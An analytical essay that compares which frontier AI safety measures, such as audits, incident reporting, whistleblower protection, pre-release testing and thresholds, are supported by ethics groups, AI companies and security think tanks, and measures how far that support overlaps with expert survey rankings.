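
Before paying to campaign for a measure, a funder needs to know who already supports it and exactly what those supporters want. Companies, civil rights groups and security think tanks publish many of their demands in letters to legislators, policy papers and comments to the government.

### Reading a position from a public document

A group may want a measure to be mandatory, prefer it to be voluntary, oppose it or not mention it. In March 2025, for example, Google told the White House that the government should be able to evaluate frontier models for national security dangers, but that the evaluations should be voluntary. It also opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets. Describing Google as simply for testing or against transparency would therefore be misleading. Just Security, an online journal of law and security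 policy, published excerpts from this comment and several others.

Google was answering a request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had commissioned in a January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so commenters had a reason to present whatever they wanted as a way to compete with China. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, defended openly released models partly by arguing that without them, much of the world would build on models from authoritarian governments. A group that left out discrimination or human extinction may have cared about it but expected the administration to be unsympathetic.

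### The comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House published 10,068 comments. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely, 31 from technology companies, their investors and industry associations, and 14 from companies in other sectors, universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also had a language model sort all the comments by type of author and by worldview:

- accelerationists, who want rapid development and little regulation
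- responsible AI advocates, who emphasise fairness, accountability and transparency
- open AI innovators, who want open-source models and shared data
- safety advocates, who want to prevent long-term and catastrophic risks
- supporters of public interest AI, who emphasise rights, consent and public welfare
- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset

The model could give each comment two labels. It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 9,583.

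The researchers first compared GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash and chose Gemini because it was cheaper. The models agreed on the type of author about 99 percent of the time and on the worldview about 85 percent of the time. If each comment has one correct worldview label, the two models' error rates must average at least 7.5 percent, and more if they sometimes make the same mistake. The researchers then refined their instructions and corrected a few errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had labelled as Big Tech. They did not report how often the final labels matched a human reader's.

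Those instructions could also affect the result. They told the model to label a comment as national security hawk if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The model could label such a comment as responsible AI only if fairness or ethics was clearly the focus, and mentioning risk governance was not enough. Since the government had asked about American leadership, the model could label commenters who repeated the government's language as hawks, whatever they thought about audits.

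The "civil society" category is a poor guide to what ethics groups want. It contains 9,318 comments, including those of individuals, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan analysed the same comments for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and counted only about 755 from organisations of any kind, so at least nine-tenths of the civil society comments must have come from individuals. Nearly all of these individuals raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

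The 45 comments that the researchers read themselves are more useful. Large technology companies broadly agreed that the government should help them build data centres, expand the energy supply and train workers. Carvão and colleagues call the alignment between industry and civil society "limited and mostly rhetorical". They disagreed most clearly about federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. Google, Meta and several investors wanted it, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Civil society groups also asked for bias audits and ways for people to challenge harmful decisions, which companies rarely mentioned.

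Companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic was the main one to argue for binding safety rules. Meta and Anthropic both treated AI as a matter of national security, but Meta wanted the government to promote exports of open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights.

In an IAPP analysis, Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan compared the organisations' comments with the plan that the White House released in July 2025. The plan included common requests for AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business, but left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. Even organisations that favoured streamlined development saw some need for guardrails. The analysis gives no counts, so it doesn't show which request was most common.

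None of these requests is among the measures that experts ranked highest. The two agendas differ in subject more than they conflict. A guardrail on high-risk uses might restrict how a bank uses AI to decide on loans, whereas a frontier audit examines the model itself, regardless of who uses it.

### Positions on nine measures

The table below compares the three groups on nine measures, mainly using documents from 2025 and 2026. "None found" means the statements discussed here contain no position on the measure, though the group may have taken one elsewhere.

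| Measure | Ethics, consumer and civic groups | AI industry | Security think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Divided between mandatory and voluntary | Want standards for it |
| Third-party audits | Mandatory | Divided between mandatory and voluntary | One group wants the methods developed first |
| Incident reporting | None found | At least one developer wants it mandatory | Want a central reporting system |
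| Whistleblower protection | Support it as a lower priority | At least one developer wants it mandatory | Support it |
| Published safety frameworks | Don't trust companies to set their own rules | Divided over compulsory disclosure | Want standards for developers' commitments |
| Information security | None found | At least one developer wants it mandatory | Want standards and government help |
| Thresholds that halt development | Some want a ban on superintelligence for now | One developer accepts a narrow power to block models | None found |
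| Registration of large training runs | None found | None found | None found |
| Government capacity to evaluate models | Some support it | Support it | Support it |

The clearest demand from the first group is in a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Twenty organisations signed it, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They asked for binding government safety standards, more examination of models before deployment, and mandatory independent audits, with states remaining free to go further. They mentioned whistleblower protection among several other measures that deserve attention, but did not include it in their minimum demands.

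The signatories also included organisations focused on extreme risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, so the letter does not reflect only what ethics groups want. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights organisations, did not sign. In 2025 it had asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The seven essays in its *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026) cover topics such as jobs, surveillance, data centres and voting, and none has a title about frontier models.

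The word "audit" therefore covers two different demands. A bias audit might check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified disabled applicants, while a frontier audit might check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Civil rights groups count as supporters of mandatory audits only if we treat the two as the same measure. Otherwise, the support for mandatory frontier audits comes from consumer and civic groups, in a letter they signed with extreme-risk groups.

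In industry, OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025, as Andrews reported for the IAPP, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that urged Congress to build on frontier AI legislation from California, New York and Illinois. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists what the national framework would include:

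- evaluating and reducing severe risks
- publishing safety frameworks
- independent audits
- incident reporting
- security for model weights
- whistleblower protection
- "meaningful accountability"

OpenAI also wanted to strengthen CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI. Its proposals therefore cover seven of the nine measures, all but registration and thresholds that would halt development. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which would include evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate could delay a release but would not necessarily stop a company from training the model or using it internally. OpenAI also supported part of a bill that month, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes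 this as the company's first backing for a federal audit mandate.

In Korpi's terms, OpenAI looks more like a consenter than a protagonist, because it backed a federal mandate only after states had acted. Some of the rules would also require little new work from OpenAI, which already publishes a governance framework designed to meet Californian and European requirements. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* gives a shorter list of core elements that states should agree on: safety frameworks, incident reporting and audits. The list omits whistleblower protection and security for model weights.

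Anthropic has a better claim to be a leading supporter of testing. In March 2025 it told the White House that, if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems". It was more cautious about letting the government stop a model. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of serious harm, meaning more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after such criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill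 after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other companies wanted less. In 2025 IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits, and the software company ServiceNow wanted voluntary standards for testing and security. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI instead of imposing rules on developers in advance. These positions may have softened since, as OpenAI's did, but companies still disagree. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. Whether the industry can be said to accept mandatory audits therefore depends on whether one leading developer's support is enough.

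Security think tanks mostly asked the government to do more itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wanted the National Security Agency to help developers resist espionage. It also wanted federal standards for protecting model weights and a central system for reporting AI incidents. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted whistleblower protections at frontier companies and a secure line for employees to report dangerous practices. It also wanted standards for testing before release and for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model shows certain capabilities.

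CSET proposed mandatory incident reporting for federal agencies that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend. It also wanted the Commerce Department to receive reports on models' weapons and cyber capabilities, but this is not the same as requiring developers to report every serious accident. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster AI adoption, proposed a national incident database but did not clearly require companies to contribute to it.

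The security groups' doubts about audits were practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a response to OpenAI's blueprint, argues that audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. Some experts in the 2024 survey had the same worry. A group can make this argument and still want audits once the methods exist.

Government capacity has the broadest support, with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, CNAS and CSET all in favour. CDT wanted the government's standards agency, NIST, to develop better ways to measure AI systems' safety and fairness. Government capacity is easy for companies to support because taxpayers bear most of the cost and a government can build expertise without having the power to block a release. Registration of training runs has no such support. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives,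 came closest to taking a position on it when it warned against reporting requirements that collect unnecessary information.

### What rival camps have written and signed together

When people from opposing camps sign the same text, it is easier to tell whether they mean the same thing. One of the most detailed examples is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change, like the change electricity brought.

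The essay grew partly out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a first draft based on conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views. It has eleven points of agreement, of which five are predictions about AI and six are mostly about what to do.

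Some of the predictions are conditional on whether "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would be far from normal. They disagree about whether it is coming soon. The three people on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

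The authors agree more directly on policy. They want frontier developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training. They support stronger whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and safe harbors for independent researchers, which Kapoor had already proposed with Klyman and Longpre. They want information about capabilities, evaluation results and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

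These proposals cover six of the nine measures, at least in outline. They omit information security, registration and thresholds that would halt development. They use "required" only for transparency. They use "should" for auditors' evaluations of models, and don't specify whether the law should compel a developer to admit auditors or what should happen if a model fails.

The remaining disagreement could affect those details. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on human values and intentions, as essential because it expects other methods of control to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other methods will continue to help. If an audit found that a model could do most AI research by itself, someone who agrees with *AI 2027* might well want to stop development, while Narayanan and Kapoor might expect real-world bottlenecks to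 keep progress manageable.

The essay also bridges only one divide, the disagreement among its writers about the speed of AI progress. They are researchers and forecasters, and none of them wrote on behalf of a company, a civil rights organisation or a security agency. Narayanan and Kapoor's skepticism about rapid progress doesn't make them representatives of ethics groups.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a far wider range of supporters and makes tougher demands. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the declaration's backers drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The backers include labour unions, evangelical leaders, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. The 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until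 there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also call for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and for criminal penalties for some executives.

No major frontier developer signed, which is unsurprising given the demands. CNAS, CSET, CDT and the Leadership Conference did not sign either, although Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, signed as an individual. The coalition is broad, but it lacks the organisations whose agreement would make its principles consensus measures.

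The public may be more receptive. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence and 9 percent disagreed. But the institute had helped write the declaration and published the poll to promote it. Another question asked voters to choose between a description that promised human control, privacy and protection for children and one that promised fast progress and few heavy rules. Voters preferred the first by 80 percent to 10, but those who chose it to protect children may have no view on frontier models.

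### One policy, several reasons

Stix and Maas think an incompletely theorized agreement, in which groups back one policy without first agreeing on why, makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and there is an urgent practical problem. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such an agreement made possible.

Writing in 2021, they argued for using it in AI policy partly because the field was still young and they expected it to become more rigid as interests and public perceptions hardened. They also feared that policymakers would treat a divided community as a collection of interest groups instead of a source of expertise. A joint proposal would confuse the public less. It could also last longer, because it would not depend on further advances in AI or become obsolete if they happened.

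Groups could support mandatory audits for different reasons. A consumer group may want them because it doesn't trust companies to check their own products. A security group may want to know whether a model could help an enemy make weapons. An AI company may prefer one national audit to a different one in every state. They can all support the same bill without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

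But such agreements are brittle. One on audits could fail as soon as the groups have to decide what auditors must look for or who can read the results. Stix and Maas also see them as a stopgap. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both to prefer a better one.

Stix and Maas wrote about two communities of scholars, one focused on near-term problems and the other on long-term ones, and assumed that both wanted responsible and ethical AI policy. That assumption is harder to make about a coalition that includes companies, which may support a rule partly because it burdens smaller rivals or prevents a stricter law. A company can also leave once it has what it wanted. Their argument still applies to such a coalition, but each group has more reason to settle the details in writing.

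### The objection that extreme risk is a distraction

Some people on the ethics side doubt that they should join such a coalition at all. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the "distraction argument" that a focus on unlikely but enormous future disasters takes talent, money and attention away from present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Under this argument, justice for those communities has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. A complaint in the other direction is that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to act on.

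AI safety and AI ethics researchers do work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If authors who published only on safety or only on ethics had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent. But just over half of the authors in the analysis had published on both subjects. The published percentages are consistent with one another if each author is counted under only one field, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the authors who had published on both or assigned them to one. If they left them out, the fields are less isolated than the 83.1 percent figure implies.

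The separation between the two fields doesn't prove that one takes resources from the other. The Action Plan is stronger evidence, because it supported work on evaluating AI systems but called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Attention to security risks continued after a change of government, while protections against some present harms did not. This fits the distraction argument, but the administration's hostility to what it called "woke AI" is enough to explain it, whether or not people worried about extreme risk contributed.

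The objection is also weaker for measures that help with both kinds of harm. CDT proposed that NIST develop standards for weapons risks and for discrimination and privacy in the same process. Stix and Maas add that present harms can leave society more vulnerable to later ones, which gives people focused on extreme risks their own reason to care about present harms. But an audit law that covers only weapons and loss of control does nothing about a biased hiring tool, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI once they pass it.

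Preemption would make the conflict more direct, because a federal frontier law could override state laws against discrimination or surveillance. Civil rights groups would then lose protections in exchange for rules about a danger they consider remote. One of the Leadership Conference's essays argues that state law is critical to protecting civil rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The groups that signed the September letter tried to avoid this trade by asking Congress for a minimum standard that states could exceed. Google and Meta wanted a national framework in order to prevent states from setting stricter rules.

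## Comparing the lists measure by measure

Experts have rated most of the nine measures compared here, and organisations have taken positions on most of them, so we can count how many highly rated measures also have broad support. The result depends heavily on the counting rules, because each survey worded its measures differently and the organisations were responding to different questions from those in the surveys.

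### One table for nine measures

The 2023 column gives a measure's rank among the fifty practices in that survey, using the best-ranked practice if several fit. The 2024 column gives the share of respondents who included the measure in their best combination of ten. For testing, both columns use risk assessment before deployment, which in 2024 explicitly included tests for dangerous capabilities. The codes for the groups mean:

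- Law: at least one organisation in the group asks for a legal duty or accepts one
- Name: at least one supports the measure in some form, such as a technical standard or a voluntary practice, without asking for a legal duty
- Not yet: a group thinks the measure depends on methods that don't exist
- Related: a group wants something similar that is not the same measure
- Objects: a group has criticised the measure
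- A dash: the survey gave no rating, or the group's statements contain no position

| Measure | 2023 rank (of 50) | 2024 share | RAND, 2025 | Ethics and civic groups | Industry | Security groups | Extreme-risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 3= | 64% | Bottom three, if mandatory | Law | Law | Not yet | Law |
| Incident reporting | 10 | 55% | – | – | Law | Name | Name |
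| Whistleblower protection | – | 54% | – | Name | Law | Name | Name |
| Testing before release | 1 | 53% | – | Law | Law | Name | Law |
| Thresholds that halt development | 16 | 45% | – | Related | Related | – | Related |
| Information security | 15 | 41% | – | – | Law | Name | – |
| Registration of large training runs | 43 | Outside the top eight | – | – | – | – | – |
| Published safety frameworks | – | – | – | Objects | Law | Name | Law |
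| Government capacity to evaluate models | – | – | – | Name | Name | Name | Name |

The RAND column is nearly empty because Romanosky and colleagues rated broad legal categories. Of the two rated highest and the three rated lowest, only mandatory audits match a row. Voluntary safety standards rated well and mandatory ones rated badly, but either could cover testing, security or published frameworks, so giving any of those rows a RAND rating would be guesswork.

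A dash does not mean that a group opposes the measure. Ethics and civic groups have a dash for incident reporting, for example, but 9 of the 14 discrimination experts in the 2024 survey put it among their top ten measures.

One company's support is enough for a "Law" in the industry column, so the column can overstate support across the industry. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint covers all six measures marked "Law", and several other companies wanted less. The last column draws on the September 2026 letter that the Future of Life Institute signed, the declaration it supports, and the joint essay by the *AI 2027* writers. This column is for comparison only, and the counts below exclude it because a consensus measure needs the support of the other three groups.

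### Top-k overlap, counted twice

Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked measures on one list that also appear on another. If *T* is the set of the top *k* measures and *B* is the set with broad support, then

overlap = (number of measures in both *T* and *B*) / *k*

Respondents to the 2024 survey rated seven of the nine measures. The four they chose most often were audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and testing, so *k* is 4.

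The first count includes any support for a measure by name, even if that support depends on better methods being developed. By this count, ethics, industry and security groups all support audits, whistleblower protection and testing. Incident reporting doesn't qualify because ethics groups have no position on it. The overlap is therefore three of four measures, or 75 percent. If a group says "not yet" to audits because it doubts the methods exist, it is also reasonable not to count that as support, and the overlap then falls to 50 percent.

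The second count includes only support for a mandatory version. No measure has "Law" in all three columns, so the overlap is zero.

If support from two of the three groups is enough, the overlap is higher, but the gap between support by name and support as a legal duty is similar. All four measures have support by name (100 percent), and two of them, audits and testing, have support as legal duties (50 percent).

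Much of the gap comes from the security groups, which mostly asked the government to act and said little about what developers should be forced to do. They might accept a law if a legislator proposed one, so zero is a low estimate of potential support. The 75 percent is a high estimate of existing support, because an organisation that endorses the idea of testing may oppose every bill that requires it.

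The mandatory overlap depends on how we code whistleblower protection. If we treat every request for such protection as a request for a law, the overlap rises from zero to one in four. One reason to code it this way is that a company's promise not to punish an employee gives her little protection if she can't enforce it. Several experts quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* also wanted regulation instead of voluntary commitments.

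Other measures change more as they become law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to set out the choices in designing an American system. Its designers would have to decide whether the agency that receives reports should also be a regulator, whether to collect reports of near misses, which incidents companies must report and which they may report voluntarily, and who else can see the information. A company could support incident reporting and still object to reporting its near misses to an agency that can fine it.

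The 2023 ranking gives a different overlap, 50 percent. Its top four among these measures are testing, audits, incident reporting and information security, and only testing and audits have support by name from all three groups. Whistleblower protection can't count towards the overlap because nobody rated it that year. It was one of the fifty further practices that respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues suggested.

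### The overlap expected by chance

Two lists will share some measures even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose there are *N* measures and *m* of them have broad support. If we pick a measure at random, the chance that it has broad support is *m*/*N*, so a random top *k* will contain on average

*k* × *m* / *N*

supported measures. For the top 8 of 27 measures, of which 10 have broad support, this is 8 × 10 / 27, or about 3. These numbers are an illustration. The 8 and the 27 match the 2024 survey, but the 10 is invented, because nobody has collected the groups' positions on all 27 measures.

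An overlap of three measures would therefore be no evidence that experts and organisations want the same things. Even an overlap of five or more would occur by chance about one time in 11. An overlap of six or more would be stronger evidence, because it would occur by chance only about one time in 70.

The nine-measure table is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the overlap. Three of the seven measures rated in 2024 have support by name, so a random top four would contain an average of 4 × 3 / 7, or about 1.7 of them. The actual top four contains all three, which would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. If the security group's "not yet" on audits isn't counted as support, only two measures have support by name, and a random top four would contain an average of 1.1 of them. The actual top four contains both, which would happen by chance 29 percent of the time.

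The rows aren't a random sample of measures either. Input filters and board risk committees were among the 2024 survey's eight priorities, but they have no row because the groups' positions on them are unknown. The percentages illustrate how counting rules affect overlap, but they don't estimate how much experts and organisations agree across the whole field.

### Where the 27 measures came from

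The chance calculation treats the list of measures as given, but researchers wrote that list, and the 2024 team took much of theirs from sources that companies had already helped to shape. Of the 110 entries they began with, the first 50 are the statements from the 2023 survey, in the same order, and the last 15 describe practices at AI companies, such as filtering training data.

The final list shows the same influence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives sources for each of its 27 measures:

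| Source | Measures citing it, of 27 | Of those, in the final eight |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 survey | 15 | 5 |
| Company documents | 8 | 0 |
| The 2023 White House commitments | 5 | 3 |
| At least one of these | 20 | 5 |

The White House commitments were voluntary promises by leading AI companies, so any measure taken from them had some industry support before the experts saw it. Measures taken from the 2023 survey have a weaker link to industry support, because only some of the survey's practices came from companies.

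The 2024 team's criteria also favoured measures that companies could accept, because one criterion was whether some companies, but not all, had already adopted the practice. This is a sensible way to find realistic proposals, but it tends to leave out ideas that every company has refused to try.

The researchers later observed that their highest-rated measures overlap with companies' existing voluntary commitments. Five of the final eight measures cite at least one of the three kinds of source, but so do 20 of the full 27, so eight measures chosen at random would include about 5.9 of them on average (8 × 20 / 27). The overlap is therefore weak evidence that experts and industry agree.

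None of the eight measures that cite company documents made the final list, so the respondents do not seem to have simply endorsed whatever companies were doing. Those eight include training a model to refuse harmful requests and making it resistant to attack. The respondents also didn't see the sources, so a company's name couldn't have swayed them directly. The shared origins mainly affected which measures they could choose.

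At least three of the participants who agreed to be named also took part in both surveys. One of them, Anthony Barrett, was lead author of a set of risk-management standards that the researchers cite for ten of the 27 measures. One person in 76 can hardly change a score, but in a small field the people who propose measures, choose them for surveys and rate them are often colleagues. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never read each other's work.

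### Splitting and merging measures

Whoever writes a list decides how much each measure covers. "Auditing" could be one item, or five if the writer separates audits of models, training data, security, company governance and tests. This choice changes *k*, *m* and *N*, and therefore the overlap.

The clearest evidence comes from *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, in which researchers at MIT extracted 831 measures from 13 documents. California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, supplied 10 of them, a profile by the US standards agency NIST supplied 203, and a British government paper supplied 170. The last two account for 45 percent of the total. Counts can differ even when the source numbers its measures. The MIT list has 51 measures from the 2023 survey and 28 from the 2024 one, although those surveys had 50 and 27.

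Counting measures and counting documents give different pictures of what is popular:

| Category | Measures | Documents, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |

Testing and auditing has four times as many measures as incident reporting, but the two categories appear in almost the same number of documents. Whistleblower protection appears in as many documents as data governance but has less than a fifth as many measures, perhaps because there are fewer ways to protect an employee than to manage a dataset. An earlier version of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* acknowledges that the researchers' choice of category boundaries influenced how common each category looks.

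The same problem affects overlap. The five practices with the highest averages in 2023 were risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, audits, safety restrictions and red teams. All except safety restrictions fall under testing or audits in the nine-measure table, so four of the five, or 80 percent, have support by name. MIT's definitions put evaluations, audits and red teams under testing and auditing, risk assessments under risk management, and safety restrictions in a third category. Two of these three categories have support, so the overlap falls to 67 percent.

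Merging further would make the comparison meaningless. MIT also sorts the measures into four broad categories, such as "operational process". Three appear in all 13 documents and the fourth in 12. At that level, the California legislature, NIST and the Future of Life Institute agree about nearly everything. The MIT team has a similar worry about the phrase "risk management", since an organisation could use it to describe almost any response to a risk.

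The 2024 survey shows how merging measures can affect their ranking. In June 2024, before the main survey, 15 people attending a conference at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California rated an earlier list of 37 measures. That list had separate entries for internal audits, chief risk officers, board risk committees, ethics reviews and "dual control" (requiring at least two people to approve critical decisions). Ethics reviews and dual control were among the five lowest-rated measures. One participant wrote of ethics reviews that "recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be."

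The researchers then combined all five into "risk-focused governance structures", which 49 percent of the main panel put in their top ten. Someone who wanted only a chief risk officer had to choose the whole package, including an ethics board. If the measures had stayed separate, few respondents would have used five of their ten choices on company governance, and perhaps none of the five would have made the final list.

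Incident reporting also combines two measures from the earlier list, telling governments and other developers about accidents and sharing information about security threats. The 2023 respondents rated two similar practices separately, and these came 10th and 20th. The combined measure had the highest effectiveness scores in the 2024 survey. Merging may not explain the rise, since the surveys differ in other ways, but an expert could have supported the combined measure because they favored only one part of it.

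### Outside thresholds and training-run registration

Thresholds that halt development are the clearest case of a measure that experts rate well and organisations don't support. They ranked first among the 37 measures at the California conference, and 78 percent of the main panel thought they would reduce weapons risks. Yet no group in the table asks for them in the form the experts rated.

In the measure that the survey asked about, an outside body sets the risk threshold. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports that 16 leading AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks that include thresholds for intolerable risk. This sounds similar, but it doesn't require an outside body to set the thresholds. A company that sets its own threshold can also decide what counts as crossing it, and can revise it when a rival gets ahead.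 One conference participant thought thresholds would be effective "if identified by legitimate 3rd parties".

Counting measures by name could therefore put thresholds on both lists and show agreement where there is a serious dispute. The table marks thresholds "Related" for the same reason. A temporary ban on superintelligence and a narrow power to block a dangerous model could both stop a company, but neither is a set of limits that an outside body writes in advance.

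Many experts didn't believe that a company under competitive pressure would halt, and others thought that nobody could define a threshold for bias or for damage to democracy. Some feared that thresholds would become a box-ticking exercise. The doubts about definition may help explain why agreement fell to 51 percent for democracy. Defining a threshold is less of a problem for weapons risks, where an evaluator can at least try to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

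Registration of large training runs did poorly with the experts, and no group supports it. Top-k overlap does not count this agreement between the two lists because it covers only the top of the ranking. Respondents in 2024 thought registration could help a government prepare for new models, but several pointed out that it would not reduce risk unless someone had the power to act on the information. One worried that it could lead to an abusive "licence to compute".

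A couple of respondents also thought registration might matter more for existential risks or laboratory accidents than for the four risks in the survey. The same could be true of thresholds. The survey had no category for losing control of AI, so a measure meant mainly to stop a dangerous system from being built could not be rated on the risk it was designed for. The mismatch between expert opinion and broad support may be larger for extreme risk than the table suggests.

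### Measures that nobody asked the experts to rate

All four groups support government capacity to evaluate models, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 survey included a question about it. Some organisations that don't specialise in AI safety also support it. According to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft told the White House that "properly resourcing NIST is vital" to American leadership in the science of measurement and standards.

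The surveys left out a government laboratory with its own engineers and computers because they covered what developers should do, and a developer can't adopt such a laboratory. The 2024 instructions made this measure even less visible. Under them, respondents had to assume that a competent regulator oversaw every measure, which is much of what the laboratory is meant to create.

Respondents noticed the gap anyway. Several doubted that governments had enough AI expertise to audit models, and others were unsure what a regulator would do with information that companies disclosed. The survey ended by asking what else a regulator could require of developers, but the answers included a government-funded safety institute, on-site inspections, regulators working inside companies, and access for government evaluators to the inner workings of models.

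It is unclear how government capacity would have ranked. Its wide support might have raised its score, or respondents might have thought that a laboratory without legal powers would do little to reduce risk. If the 2024 panel had placed it in the top four instead of incident reporting, the overlap by name would have been 100 percent. If it had come last, the overlap would have stayed at 75 percent, but a widely supported measure would have been among the experts' least favoured.

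DNA-order screening is missing for a similar reason, since DNA manufacturers would have to carry it out. It was part of the package of safeguards that biosecurity experts expected to reduce epidemic risk, but it doesn't appear even in the 2024 respondents' long list of suggested measures. It can't count as a consensus measure because the positions of ethics, industry and security groups are unknown. AI companies would have an obvious reason to accept it, since others would do most of the work.

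This gap is common in the field. The MIT researchers found that their 13 documents contained much less about what regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities could do than about the duties of organisations that develop or deploy AI. A ranking drawn from such documents can be used to identify the best measures for developers, but not to judge whether the next million dollars would do more good at an AI company, a government laboratory or a DNA manufacturer.

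### Why information security divides the experts

Security groups and at least one leading developer want stronger protection for model weights, but far more members of the 2024 panel expected it to reduce weapons risks than to reduce bias.

The comments explain most of the difference. A stolen model is useful to someone who wants to attack a power grid or make a weapon. But discrimination usually comes from customers using a legitimate model badly, which security doesn't prevent. One expert thought security might also do little against misinformation, because weaker public models can already produce it. A measure like this looks mediocre when averaged over four risks, even if it is excellent against one of them.

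Some experts doubted the value of security even against the risks where it should help most. Several thought its value depends on how much more dangerous private models are than the ones anyone can download, and one pointed out that the theft of a leading model had no precedent. Another called security a "bare minimum" that nobody would oppose but that would do little for safety. If respondents expected developers to protect their weights anyway, they had less reason to use one of their ten choices on security.

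The 2023 scores also seem to depend on the level of security. "Adequate measures" against espionage came 15th of the fifty practices, while security that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies came 25th. A security group that wants protection against a foreign state wants something much closer to the intelligence-agency level, which would be expensive and could slow down a company's own researchers.

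Security groups also consider the damage that model theft would do to export controls, which the 2024 survey didn't ask about. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to make it harder for rivals to train powerful models, but a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. Carvão and colleagues report that Anthropic made this argument to the White House in 2025, warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Such a theft would be a disaster for national security even if nobody used the model to cause an epidemic or a blackout.

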